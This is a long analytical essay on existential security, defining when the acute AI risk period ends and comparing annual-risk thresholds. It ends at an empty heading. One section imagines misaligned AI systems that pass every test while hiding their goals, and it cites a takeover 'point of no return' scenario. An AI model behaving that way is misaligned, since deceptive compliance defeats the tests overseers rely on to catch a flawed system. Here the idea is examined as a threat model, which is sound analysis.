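# Existential security as the end of the acute AI risk period

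## The acute risk period, existential security and yearly risk

Existential security is a state in which the risk of human extinction, or of some equally permanent disaster, is low and stays low. Toby Ord, a moral philosopher at Oxford University, gave the term this meaning in his book *The Precipice* (2020). Writers on AI strategy usually aim instead to end the "acute risk period", the time during which someone could soon cause such a disaster, above all by building advanced AI. Ending that period does not necessarily bring existential security, because even a small risk adds up over time if it never goes away. Few plans for ending the period state how much risk may remain afterwards.

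### What counts as an existential catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential, such as a collapse of civilisation or a dystopia from which humanity never recovers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose work in the early 2000s launched the study of these risks, defined them in much this way. *High risk, low reward*, a philosophy paper on the value of preventing such catastrophes, uses his definition.

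The case for classing a dystopia with the death of everyone starts from the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of two wars. One kills ninety-nine percent of the world's population, and recovery takes centuries. The other kills everybody. Parfit held that the second would be many times worse, because it would also take away every life and achievement that would have come later.

If most of the badness lies there, a death toll is a poor guide to what belongs in the category. The war that leaves one percent alive is horrific, but it is no existential catastrophe as long as the survivors' descendants rebuild. Suppose they never can. People go on living, yet nearly everything that made extinction so much worse is gone all the same. A worldwide tyranny that nobody can ever overthrow has the same effect by another route. (Someone who gives little weight to people who may never exist will find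 Parfit's comparison less convincing, and has less reason to group these outcomes together.)

Because an existential catastrophe is permanent, humanity can lose its long-term potential only once. "Surviving" a period therefore means reaching its end without that loss. A population under a permanent tyranny has not survived in this sense, although its members are alive. For simplicity, the models in *High risk, low reward* treat every existential catastrophe as extinction. This changes how much value remains after a catastrophe but not the chance of avoiding one.

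### Why AI is supposed to make the danger acute

In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord summarises his argument that humans control their own future because of their cognitive abilities, and that a more intelligent system could take that control away. He put the chance that someone builds such a system within a hundred years at about 50%, and the chance that humanity then loses its potential at 20%, giving a 10% risk overall. He put total existential risk for the century at about one in six. These are one person's judgements from early 2020, and nobody can check them against an observed frequency.

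The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI 2017), a research nonprofit, concluded that humanity has to end the acute risk period before it settles its long-term future, because people who rush that decision will probably make it badly.

The word "acute" distinguishes this danger from the older background risk of natural disasters, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions, which have always been able to end humanity. Ord thinks that all natural risks together cannot come to much more than one in 10,000 per century, so his estimate for the present century is over a thousand times the natural level. Nearly all of the difference comes from things people do or build. People hope to bring the risk down again because they could, in principle, stop doing or building these things, or learn to do so safely.

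### Existential security: one phrase, two uses

The phrase "existential security" entered this debate slightly before Ord's book. In a September 2018 podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Moral uncertainty and the path to AI alignment with William MacAskill*, the philosopher described a "long reflection", a period of perhaps a million years in which humanity would think about where it ought to be heading. He said society must first "reduce extinction risks down basically to zero", and he called the result a position of "kind of existential security". He used the phrase only in passing, and he thought it very unlikely that events would follow such an orderly course.

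Ord developed the idea at length and made existential security the first phase of a strategy for humanity. His condition is broader than the one in MacAskill's remark because it covers unrecoverable collapse and dystopia as well as extinction. It is also more lenient because it allows some risk to remain, since Ord thinks zero risk is impossible to achieve.

The entry *Existential security* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site where many researchers of existential risk publish and argue, has a still shorter definition: "a stable state of negligible existential risk". "Negligible" sounds stricter than Ord's "low". "Stable" could mean that the yearly risk holds at one level, or only that it never climbs back up. All of these authors have roughly the same thing in mind, I would not hesitate to

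 say, but "basically zero", "low" and "negligible" are not numbers, and a plan cannot aim at them until somebody supplies one.

The international relations scholar Nathan Sears used "existential security" differently. *Existential Security* (Sears, 2020) proposed a framework for security policy that aims to protect humankind, whereas national security aims to protect the state. Sears argued that thinking in terms of national security could make threats to humanity's survival worse. A government could follow a policy like the one he proposed for decades while the yearly risk stayed high, and its citizens would still have no existential security in Ord's sense.

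Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, credit Sears with breaking new ground but worry about how the framework could be used. In security politics, calling something a threat to survival is a way to justify exceptional measures. A threat is direct and imminent, whereas a risk may be distant and uncertain. Hobson and Corry fear that emergency measures against risks could spread without limit, and that a global elite could pursue its own interests in humanity's name. Their worry about Sears's framework also applies to Ord's condition, because if the risk has to stay low forever, nobody can say when the protective measures may end.

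Sears's usage is still current. *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025) builds on it, and also uses the term for a state of high security against threats to humanity, which is closer to Ord's meaning.

### The time of perils

The idea that humanity must get through a dangerous period to reach safer times is older than either term. The astronomer Carl Sagan called this period the "time of perils". He imagined intelligent life arising on many planets, discovering science and soon afterwards gaining the means to destroy itself. Some of these civilisations survive by placing limits on what anyone may do, while others perish. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he largely shares Sagan's diagnosis that humanity has grown more powerful without becoming correspondingly wiser.

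Parfit held a similar view. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he called the next few centuries the most important in human history, and in the second volume of *On What Matters* (2011) he wrote that "we live during the hinge of history". He thought that if people act wisely for a few centuries, humanity will survive its most dangerous period. MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, quotes both passages and argues that the hinge claim is false. But his argument is about how much influence people alive today have over the future, and a century could be very dangerous without giving anyone much power to change the outcome. So one can agree with MacAskill and still expect the danger to pass.

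The modern version is the time of perils hypothesis, which holds that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. It combines a claim about the present with a forecast, and each needs its own evidence. Ord's estimate of one in six, if correct, supports only the claim about the present. For the forecast, he points out that such high risk cannot last more than a handful of centuries, because people will either reduce it or succumb to it. That is right, but it means the period could end in catastrophe instead of safety. *High risk, low reward* argues at length that the forecast lacks good support.

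### Yearly risk and the chance of survival

Annual risk, also called the hazard rate, is the probability that an existential catastrophe happens in a given year if none has happened before. Cumulative risk is the sum of the annual risks over a period.

Suppose the annual risk is the same every year, and call it p. The chance of getting through one year is 1 − p. The chance of getting through two is (1 − p) × (1 − p), and so on, so the chance of surviving T years is

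(1 − p)^T ≈ e^(−pT)

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 1 − p is very close to −p when p is small. The product pT in the exponent is the cumulative risk. *High risk, low reward* has the same formula with centuries instead of years.

If the annual risk stays at 0.1%, the cumulative risk over 1,000 years is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1, and the chance of survival is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. Cumulative risk is a sum of yearly risks, not a probability, so a value of 1 does not mean certain catastrophe. Over longer periods it rises well past 1, while the chance of survival falls towards zero.

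For comparison, Ord's estimate of a 10% risk from AI over a hundred years, spread evenly, comes to just over 0.1% a year. The table gives the chance of survival for several constant levels of yearly risk.

| Annual risk | 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years | 1,000,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | below 0.01% | near zero | near zero |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | below 0.01% | near zero |
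| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% | near zero |
| 1 in a million | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 37% |
| 1 in ten million | 99.999% | 99.99% | 99.9% | 90% |

Cutting the annual risk to a tenth lets humanity last ten times as long at the same odds, but the chance of survival still falls over time. The formula supports Ord's remark about the handful of centuries. At a risk of one in six per century, the chance of surviving ten centuries is (5/6)^10, or about 16%.

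Ord also infers the level of natural risk from how long humanity has survived. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries. If the risk had been 1% per century throughout, the chance of lasting that long would have been about two in a billion, so the natural risk was almost certainly far lower. We have no such track record for advanced AI or engineered pandemics, which is a large part of why estimates of those risks rest on judgement.

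The formula treats p as known. If the annual risk is instead equally likely to be zero or 0.2%, the average is still 0.1%, but the chance of surviving 1,000 years rises to about 57%, because humanity survives for certain in the first case and has about a 14% chance in the second. Using the average risk in the formula therefore understates the chance of long-run survival. The correction can be large, but it depends on assigning a substantial probability to extremely low risk, which requires an argument.

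How low the annual risk must be for the acute risk period to end depends on how long humanity has to last. A 90% chance of surviving 1,000 years requires an annual risk of no more than about one in 10,000. For the same chance of completing MacAskill's million-year reflection, the limit is about one in ten million. Anyone who declares the acute risk period over has to specify an annual risk and how long it must hold, or explain why the risk will keep falling.

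## When a period of danger counts as over

People who want to end the acute risk period have different goals. MIRI wanted a respite, during which nobody would have to settle humanity's future in a hurry. On LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, the goal is a condition in which no single act could destroy everyone. Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), wants humanity to bring the risk down to "a sustainable level", which means safety that lasts. A world can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others, so people who agree that the period has to end can still disagree about whether a given plan would end it.

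### A respite

In its 2017 strategy, MIRI reasoned backwards in eight steps from the future it hopes for. It asked for the most likely way to reach that future, treated the answer as the next goal, and repeated the question until it reached something people could work on immediately.

1. Humanity works out what the best long-run future would be and brings it about.
2. To do this well it needs a stable period, during which the relevant people can build up whatever knowledge and abilities the decision takes.
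3. Before the stable period can begin, the acute risk period has to end.
4. Ending it takes a risk-mitigating technology. MIRI thought that several future technologies might serve, but did not name them.
5. The likeliest way to get one soon enough is to have artificial general intelligence (AGI) develop it. AGI is AI that can handle roughly the whole range of intellectual work that people do. MIRI had in mind systems that carry out a fairly small set of concrete science and engineering tasks.
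6. For this, developers need a "minimal aligned AGI". An aligned system reliably does what its developers intend, and a minimal one has only the capabilities that the job requires.
7. The developers need a big enough lead over their competitors to spend time on safety. They also have to understand how their system works, part by part.
8. Leading researchers therefore have to steer towards kinds of AGI that people can understand and align. MIRI aimed its own research at this last step.

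In *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"*, Rob Bensinger of MIRI later corrected two misreadings. Some readers had taken the list for MIRI's own plan, but it describes what MIRI would be least surprised to see if things turn out well. Others had read "minimal aligned" as "minimally aligned" and thought MIRI was recommending that developers do as little safety work as possible. MIRI meant that developers should over-engineer the system for safety and leave out every unnecessary capability, because each extra capability is one more thing to align.

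Steps 4 to 8 are forecasts about how the end state, which is set out in the first three steps, will be reached. Someone who thinks a treaty could achieve it without any new technology can reject steps 4 to 8 and still accept the first three.

None of the eight steps includes a level of risk. The closest is in the argument for step 3, where MIRI worries about AGI carrying "a significant chance of causing an existential catastrophe over the next few decades". MIRI did not say how small that chance must be to no longer count as significant, or how long the stable period has to last. Its test is whether people can think the matter through without a deadline. The tolerable yearly risk then depends on how long the thinking takes. Humanity can tolerate a yearly risk ten thousand times higher if the thinking takes a century than if it takes a million years.

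"Respite" is the right word because MIRI expected some of the hardest work to happen during the stable period, such as solving the full alignment problem for fully autonomous AGI. When that period begins, the danger is held off but still exists, because humanity may not yet know how to safely build the AI it eventually wants.

A respite could still be very valuable. People around MIRI call the kind of action that would win one a "pivotal act". According to *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, they are supposed to reserve the term for actions that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later". Winning thirty quiet years could meet that standard if people use them well.

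### Immunity from any single act

A LessWrong entry defines the acute risk period as the time during which the whole of civilisation could be destroyed, for example by a nuclear war or by an AGI that quickly becomes more powerful than the rest of humanity combined. By this definition, humanity is safe once it is mature, both technologically and as a civilisation, and has spread so far across the stars that "no one act could destroy everyone". The entry is only a stub, so it would be unfair to scrutinise every word, but its wording does raise some real difficulties.

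One problem with this definition is that it counts any possibility of destroying civilisation, however unlikely. Suppose the nuclear powers keep their arsenals, but the chance that anyone uses them falls to one in a trillion a year. Destroying civilisation is still possible, so by this definition the acute risk period continues, although hardly anyone would worry about a risk that small.

The words "no one act" create the opposite problem, because humanity could perish through many acts, or through a slow decline that nobody chose. Every settlement might depend on machines with the same hidden flaw. Spreading out protects people against disasters that stay on one planet, such as an asteroid impact or a nuclear war. It protects them much less against a hostile AI that can travel between the stars as easily as they can.

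Under the LessWrong definition, the period might also count as "acute" for thousands of years after the danger had shrunk to almost nothing. In *The Precipice*, Ord explains that to settle another star, a ship has to accelerate, survive the voyage, slow down and build a base from what it finds there. In the Future of Life Institute's *The Precipice* (2020), a podcast interview named after the book, he said that ships able to cover about seven light years in one hop would let humanity settle the whole galaxy, but he thought that lasting long enough would be harder. If so, humanity has to reduce the risk long before it lives around many stars.

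### Lasting safety

Ord calls the present period the Precipice and suggests that it began with the first atomic test. Existential security is the first of three phases in his strategy for humanity, followed by the Long Reflection and then by humanity achieving its potential.

The first phase has two strands, which Ord calls preserving and protecting humanity's potential. Preserving it means getting out of immediate danger, mostly by working on the most pressing risks, while protecting it means setting up lasting safeguards. Ord compares the first to fighting the latest fire, and the second to making changes so that fire never again poses a serious threat. He thinks this doesn't require foreseeing every future risk, as long as humanity is firmly on course to deal with each new risk from the start or avoid it altogether. In the book's introduction, Ord describes the goal as becoming "the kind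 of society that will never pose such risks to itself again".

In the EA Forum entry on existential security, the preserving strand deals with short-term risks and the protecting strand with long-term ones. The entry describes protecting as "virtually eliminating all future risks" and making eventual failure impossible. Ord doesn't need failure to be impossible, since he accepts that some risk will always remain.

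Ord's phases closely resemble the first three steps of MIRI's chain. In both, humanity escapes the danger, takes its time to think, and then acts on its conclusions. They differ on what must be in place before the thinking starts. MIRI was content to hold off the danger and solve the rest during the stable period. Ord puts lasting safeguards in the first phase, although he thinks people can work on preserving humanity's potential and protecting it at the same time. A world that has preserved its potential but not yet protected it could therefore be in MIRI's stable period while still in Ord's first phase.

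If people start reflecting before the safeguards exist, a new danger may stop them before they finish. But if they build permanent institutions first, they may settle part of the long-term future before anyone has thought it through, which is the mistake MIRI wanted to avoid.

The difference between a respite and lasting safety is easy to state in terms of annual risk. Write h₁ for the annual risk in the first year, h₂ for the second, and so on. Humanity has a respite of D years if

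h₁ + h₂ + … + h_D

is small. It has lasting safety if the sum stays small when it runs over the whole future. Lasting safety therefore includes a respite of any length, whereas a respite guarantees nothing about the year after it ends. Immunity from any single act does not appear in these sums at all. It rules out one way for the terms to be large and leaves the others alone.

### AI risk or all existential risk?

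Ord's Precipice covers every existential risk. It began with nuclear weapons, and the two emerging dangers that most concern him are engineered pathogens and AI. The LessWrong definition also includes nuclear war. MIRI's scope is less clear, because it argued for step 3 from the danger of AGI alone but then concluded that "addressing acute existential risks takes temporal priority", which could refer to any acute existential risk.

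Suppose Ord's estimates for this century are right, with a 10% existential risk from AI and a total risk of one in six, and that somebody removes the AI risk completely. If the AI risk is independent of the others, the chance of surviving the century rises from 5/6 to 5/6 ÷ 0.9, or about 92.6%, which leaves a risk of about 7.4%. If the risk stayed at that level every century, humanity would have a 46% chance of lasting ten centuries, compared with 16% at one in six. Removing the AI risk would be one of the greatest achievements in history, but humanity would still be far from existential security.

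(The independence assumption is doubtful. AI could help somebody design a pathogen, or help everybody else to stop one.)

MIRI's reasoning supports counting existential risks from every source, not only AI. MIRI wanted the acute risk period to end because people make bad decisions under time pressure. If engineered pandemics had a significant chance of ending humanity within a few decades, governments would be just as rushed, and the stable period would not give them time to decide well.

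A separate milestone for AI has some merit, because people who work on AI cannot be responsible for every laboratory that handles viruses, and they need to know when their own part is done. But announcing that milestone as the end of the danger overall would be misleading. It is also hard to decide which risks count as AI risks. If a terrorist uses an AI system to design a pathogen, for example, it is unclear whether the resulting pandemic is an AI catastrophe, but someone measuring total risk does not need to decide.

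Counting all existential risks makes MIRI's route harder, though. MIRI hoped that a small set of tasks would be enough to end the risk period. If ending it also means stopping engineered pandemics, the AGI may need more capabilities, and by Bensinger's argument each of them adds difficulty and new ways to fail. Developers therefore have a reason to prefer the narrow criterion, which lets them build a simpler system, even though the future they want depends on the total risk.

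### Four hard cases

The definitions differ most clearly in worlds where only some of the danger has gone. The table shows whether the period of danger counts as over under each definition in four such worlds, and several of the results look wrong.

| World | MIRI: respite | LessWrong: no single act | Ord: lasting safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 30-year enforced halt that could lapse | Over at first, but not towards the end | Not over | Not over |
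| A permanent tyranny | Acute risk over, but no stable period | Over, if the regime is mature and spans many stars | Over on the wording, but not on the purpose |
| Hidden misaligned AI | Seems over, but is not | Not over | Depends on the kind of probability |
| Alignment solved, rivals still armed | Not over | Not over | Not over, unless humanity would recover from the war |

### A halt that could lapse

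Suppose every country able to build advanced AI agrees to stop for thirty years. Inspectors enforce the agreement, and it lapses unless all the parties renew it. They might not renew it because, as Ord told the Future of Life Institute, if one country holds off, others might run ahead.

On MIRI's wording, a 30-year halt ends the acute risk from AI on its first day, since AGI no longer carries a significant chance of catastrophe over the next few decades. In year 25 the same test fails because the halt is about to end, even though nobody has broken a rule. That is an odd sense of "over", though it fairly describes a respite. The deadline also matters, because thirty years might be enough to solve alignment but far too short to work out the best long-run future, and people who know when the halt ends will be in a hurry well before then.

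By Ord's standard, the danger is not over. If the annual risk is 0.01% during the thirty-year halt and 1% afterwards, humanity has a 99.7% chance of surviving the halt but only a 37% chance of surviving the century after it. If nothing else changes during the halt, it postpones the catastrophe without making it less likely in the end.

"Not over" seems right, but that description alone leaves out how much the halt has achieved. The Cuban Missile Crisis shows why it is useful to say both that a crisis has ended and that the danger continues. In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and Ord puts the chance that it would have become a nuclear war at between 10% and 50%. After a week of open confrontation the Soviet government backed down. The crisis had ended, and everyone alive had reason to be glad. Yet the arsenals remained, and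 false alarms continued even after the Cold War. *Book Review*, which discusses Ord's book, describes the whole of the twentieth and twenty-first centuries as a sort of Cuban Missile Crisis. In those terms, the thirty-year halt ends a short crisis while the longer one continues.

The same is true of current proposals to delay AI, such as *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo discusses in an episode listed on Lawfare's *Latest in Podcasts and Multimedia*.

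One argument against making the halt permanent appears in Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, which quotes Ord's view that "an irrevocable relinquishment of further technology progress" would itself count as an existential catastrophe if humanity's potential greatly exceeds what it has today. He compares it to parents deciding not to educate their child, which causes no immediate suffering but may destroy the child's prospects. A permanent ban on one kind of AI gives up less than a ban on all new technology, though how much less depends on how many of the best futures need that kind of AI.

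### A tyranny with nothing left to lose

Suppose one government controls the whole world and nobody can ever overthrow it. Most people live in misery. The government watches every laboratory and tolerates no rivals, so there is hardly any chance of war, pandemic or runaway AI.

In a world where an existential catastrophe has already happened, existential risk seems to be low, and it will stay low. Read literally, both Ord's definition and the shorter one on the EA Forum count this world as existentially secure. Ord plainly does not want that result, because his first phase is meant to preserve humanity's potential, which this world has lost. The definition should therefore also require that no existential catastrophe has happened yet. Annual risk is already defined on that condition, so after a catastrophe it is undefined rather than low.

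The LessWrong definition handles this case worst. If the regime has advanced technology and settlements around many stars, no single act can destroy everyone, so by that definition the acute risk period is over. One could reply that a tyranny is not "civilizationally mature", but then the definition depends almost entirely on that phrase, which someone has to define. The acute risk has also ended on MIRI's wording. The 2017 strategy avoids a bad result because its second step requires a stable period to let people reach good conclusions about the long-term future, and the subjects of this government cannot act on any conclusion they reach.

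In practice nobody may know whether such a regime is permanent. The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves takes up this difficulty. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers defining a catastrophe by the expected value that it destroys. Leaving out some technical detail, an event C is an existential catastrophe if

V − V_C > α (V − V_X)

Here V is the expected value of the future before the event, V_C is the expected value if C happens, and V_X is the expected value if humanity goes extinct at once and without pain. α is the share of humanity's future that has to be lost. Greaves suggests 90%, but thinks 50% would also be reasonable.

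Suppose life under the tyranny adds nothing of value, but people have a one-in-five chance of overthrowing it and regaining the future they had expected. The takeover then destroys 80% of the expected value. That is an existential catastrophe if α is 50%, but not if α is 90%. In the second case, humanity could still lose most of its remaining potential, and the period of danger continues.

Greaves also describes a "secret lock-in", in which a dictatorship takes over the world and a resistance movement reasonably hopes to defeat it. Only the regime's inner circle knows that powerful AI has made its rule permanent. If we measure a catastrophe by how much the news of an event lowers our expectations, then learning about the lock-in would itself count as one. Greaves prefers to ask what an event would bring about. On that view the catastrophe was the takeover, because discovering the lock-in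 does not cause it. The time of perils therefore ended in catastrophe when the regime took power, although the resistance thinks it is still going on.

### A world that only looks safe

AI systems could run the laboratories, the power grids and most of the economy, and pass every test, while still being misaligned. They would behave well only because acting on their own goals would fail at that point.

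In this world nobody feels any time pressure, and a government might well announce that the stable period had begun. The hurry has gone but the danger that justified it remains, which separates two things that MIRI's criterion treats together. The seventh step in the chain is meant to prevent this by requiring developers to account for what all of the AGI-level computation in their system is doing. But that requirement is part of one way of reaching the stable period, not part of the period's definition, so a world that became calm in another way might not meet it.

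Whether existential risk is "low" here depends on which kind of probability is meant. Greaves distinguishes the probability of an event on somebody's evidence from its objective chance. (She has in mind everyday chances, like a coin's one-half chance of landing heads, which make sense even if physics fixes every toss in advance.) The risk may be tiny on the evidence that people in this world have, but the chance of a catastrophe is high because of what the systems are like. Surely the danger is not over, so Ord's condition should be about chances, though unfortunately people can only act on their evidence.

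It may also already be too late to reduce the risk. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Kokotajlo argues that the date to worry about is the point of no return, when people who want to reduce the risk can no longer do much about it. This might come years before any AI holds political power. In one of his examples, weak AI systems have spread through the economy and make so much money that nobody can win the political fight to slow things down. He adds that people might lose their influence gradually. Similarly, in the passages that Convergence Analysis quotes, Ord dates a climate catastrophe from the point of no return, even if the worst effects come much later.

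In the world that looks safe, the acute risk period continues if people can still find the fault and replace the systems, because the catastrophe is still ahead. If they can't, humanity has already lost its future, as it has under the tyranny.

As long as the catastrophe has not happened, the LessWrong definition correctly implies that the period is not over, because the systems could destroy civilisation. But it would imply the same about a world with equally powerful AI systems that were entirely trustworthy, so its answer does not depend on the actual problem in this case, which is that the systems are untrustworthy.

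### Solved alignment and armed rivals

Suppose researchers solve alignment and everybody uses the solution. Each great power has AI that does exactly what its government wants, but the governments still distrust one another and use their AI to build new weapons.

It seems clear that the acute risk period can continue after alignment is solved, so it is not the same as the danger of misaligned AI. In MIRI's 2017 strategy, developers first build an aligned AGI, and somebody then has to use it to end the acute risk period. Governments in an arms race are also very far from unhurried reflection.

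The period is not over by the LessWrong definition either, since its first example of destroying civilisation is a nuclear war.

Ord's condition gives a less obvious answer, because a ruinous war need not be an existential catastrophe. He told the Future of Life Institute that he guessed humanity would survive a full-scale nuclear war, though he said this was not clear. Suppose such a war has a 1% chance of breaking out each year, and humanity fails to recover from one such war in a thousand. The annual existential risk from war is then 1 in 100,000. Over the next thousand years, humanity could expect about ten of these wars and would still have a 99% chance of keeping its long-term potential.

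Nobody living through that millennium would say the period of danger had ended. MIRI's test handles this case better, because people rebuilding after one war and preparing for the next do not have a stable period in which to think. A defender of Ord could answer that the figure of one in a thousand is far too optimistic, because repeated wars would wear down humanity's ability to recover, and frightened governments would take more risks with new weapons and with AI. That is probably true of real wars, but it does not follow from the definition alone.

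## Fixed yearly levels that have been proposed

The simplest way to define the end of the acute risk period is to choose a level of annual risk and say the period is over once the risk falls below that level and stays there. Proposed levels range from one in a thousand per year down to less than one in a billion billion. People worked out nearly all of them for other purposes: to set a discount rate, to regulate nuclear waste, or to decide whether to switch on a particle collider.

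### A level needs a horizon

For a 90% chance of surviving T years at a constant annual risk p, (1 − p)^T has to equal 0.9. The natural logarithm of 0.9 is about −0.105, so

p ≈ 0.105 / T

For a 99% chance the numerator drops to about 0.01.

| Horizon | Highest annual risk for a 90% chance of survival | Highest annual risk for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 1 in 950 | 1 in 9,950 |
| 1,000 years | 1 in 9,500 | 1 in 99,500 |
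| 1 million years | 1 in 9.5 million | 1 in 99.5 million |
| 1 billion years | 1 in 9.5 billion | 1 in 99.5 billion |
| 1 trillion years | 1 in 9.5 trillion | 1 in 99.5 trillion |

The last row bears on whether any fixed level could be enough. Suppose humanity's future must end in a trillion years, for example because the last stars die. A constant annual risk of 1 in 100 trillion would then add up to about 1%. So Ord's demand that the risk keep falling is not strictly necessary if the future is finite and the level is low enough. If the future has no end, no constant level is enough. The economics paper *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) shows that the chance of surviving forever is above zero only if the cumulative risk is finite, and a constant risk adds up without limit.

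It is easy to forget the time horizon when judging a risk, and physicists have done so. In the late 1990s, some people worried that a new collider at Brookhaven might create "killer strangelets", hypothetical particles that would set off a reaction consuming the whole Earth. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent 2003) recounts that one group of physicists put the risk below 2 in 100 million for the collider's ten-year run, and added that it would be safe to run the machine for 500 million years. At 2 in 100 million per run, the risks over the 50 million runs in that period add up to 1, which means a 63% chance of losing the Earth at some point.

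### Two figures from economics

The *Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* (2006), which Nicholas Stern led for the British government, used an extinction probability of 0.1% a year to help set its discount rate, the rate at which costs and benefits count for less the further in the future they are. One reason to count them for less is that nobody may be around to experience them.

Stern's 0.1% a year is not an outlandish assumption about the present, since Ord's estimate of one in six per century comes to about 0.18% a year. But it is far too high a level at which to declare the danger over, because it leaves humanity about one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought Stern's figure was at least ten times too high. A risk of 0.01% a year would give humanity decent odds of lasting a thousand years, but not much longer.

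Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, asks whether faster science is worth the danger that it will help people engineer deadly viruses. In his model, the benefits outweigh the harms as long as the new dangers add less than roughly 0.15% a year to mortality. This number looks similar to the other proposed levels, but it measures deaths within a surviving population, since the model assumes that no catastrophe ends civilisation. Policymakers who mistook it for a tolerable annual risk of extinction would be accepting a 22% chance that humanity survives a thousand years.

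When Clancy includes extinction in the model, there is no longer a fixed break-even level. The answer then depends on how much the long-run future is worth and whose forecasts one believes.

### The natural extinction rate

Another obvious threshold is the extinction risk humanity has always faced from natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. If people reduced the risk from their own activities to that level, they would be roughly as safe from extinction as their distant ancestors. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) estimated how high the natural risk could be.

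Snyder-Beattie and colleagues estimated limits on the yearly rate of extinction from natural causes using how long humanity has survived, as Ord does in his book, rather than adding up known hazards, because any such list might leave something out. At a rate of 1 in 87,000 a year, a species would have a one-in-ten chance of lasting 200,000 years, the shortest age that the fossils allow for *Homo sapiens*. At 1 in 14,000, the chance would be one in a million. They therefore hold with modest confidence that the natural rate is below 1 in 87,000, and are nearly certain that it is below 1 in 14,000. Counting from the emergence of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, lowers the one-in-ten bound to 1 in 870,000.

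Survivorship may bias these bounds, because only a species that has lasted can look back on its record. In the simplest model, a species gains the ability to study its own past by chance, with the same probability each year. Correcting for the bias then loosens the bounds by less than a factor of two. If the extinction rate had been very high, most of the species lucky enough to develop science would have done so early and would be looking back on a short record, whereas humanity's record is long.

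The bias becomes severe only if scientific observers need a nearly fixed time to develop, close to the full 200,000 years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible. Some communities in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia, so the timing seems to have varied widely.

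The figure of 1 in 870,000 is an upper bound, and the true rate could be much lower, but other evidence suggests the figure isn't very far off. Hominin species had a median lifespan of about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after correcting for gaps in the fossil record, which is consistent with a constant risk of roughly one in a million a year. Ord's estimate in *The Precipice* of about one in 10,000 per century is the same rate. 80,000 Hours' *The case for reducing existential risks* cites an earlier and looser calculation by Ord, in which all natural risks together were very unlikely to exceed 1 in 300 per century. The underlying risk did not change between Ord's two estimates, so anyone who adopts "the natural level" as a target has to say which figure they mean.

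If total extinction risk stays at the natural level of 1 in 870,000 a year, humanity has a 99.9% chance of surviving a thousand years but only about a 32% chance of surviving a million. If natural hazards alone carry that much risk and human technology adds the same amount again, the chance of surviving a million years falls to 10%. More than 99% of all species that ever existed are extinct, so matching the natural rate is a modest goal for long-term survival.

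The bound also can't be used to argue that humanity has already reached this level, because it applies only to risks that have stayed constant or declined over human history. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between 1 in 3 and 1 in 2. If one nuclear war in a thousand leads to extinction, even his lower figure implies an extinction risk of 1 in 3,000 for that year, more than four times the near-certain bound on all natural risks combined.

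### A ceiling for AI

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, proposed a limit specifically for AI in December 2025, in pre-trial testimony for Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. According to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, Russell said that the extinction risk from AI should be comparable to the background risk from asteroids, or lower. He thought humanity would accept a level "closer to 1 in 100 million per year" as reasonable.

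In an interview, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), he arrived at a similar level using a different argument. If an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown is one in ten million a year, he argued, then an acceptable chance of extinction has to be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He concluded that today's AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow".

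That last ratio assumes a time period without stating it. It implies a risk of 0.1% a year, which is 100,000 times one in 100 million, or a million times one in a billion. The article sets Russell's remark beside technology executives' estimates, such as 10% from Sundar Pichai of Google and 25% from Dario Amodei of Anthropic, but converting a figure like 10% to an annual risk requires a time period. Spread over a century, 10% is about 0.1% a year, which fits Russell's ratio. If the whole 10% falls within the next decade, the annual risk is about 1%, and the systems exceed the limit by ten times the factor he gave.

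Russell's ceiling on extinction risk is also surprisingly generous to AI developers. It is 10 to 100 times lower than the ceiling for a meltdown, which would make sense if extinction were 10 to 100 times as bad. A meltdown kills less than a hundredth of the people on Earth, so by any ordinary calculation of expected harm, the ceiling for extinction should be lower.

Kent cites an estimate that an asteroid 10 kilometres across hits the Earth with a probability of about one in 100 million a year. Humans might survive the impact, so the extinction risk is between one in 100 million and one in a billion a year, the same range as Russell's. People involved in collider policy at Brookhaven and at CERN, the European physics laboratory, had discussed a rule of this kind, the "asteroid test", which permits an artificial extinction risk below about one in a billion a year.

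The asteroid test is about a thousand times stricter than the bound of 1 in 870,000, although both are supposed to represent "natural risk". The test counts only one hazard, which astronomers can estimate quite well, while the bound has to cover every natural hazard, including those nobody has thought of. The length of the human record also limits how low the bound can be.

Kent objects to the asteroid test because an unavoidable risk does not normally justify adding an avoidable one. Everyone alive today will die within about 120 years, but an industry that killed an extra 10,000 people a year without their consent could hardly justify those deaths by noting that far more people die naturally. People may also learn to deflect asteroids, in which case the permitted level of artificial risk should fall too. This objection to the reasoning seems right, but the number might still be a good target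 for other reasons.

### Scaling up from radiation limits

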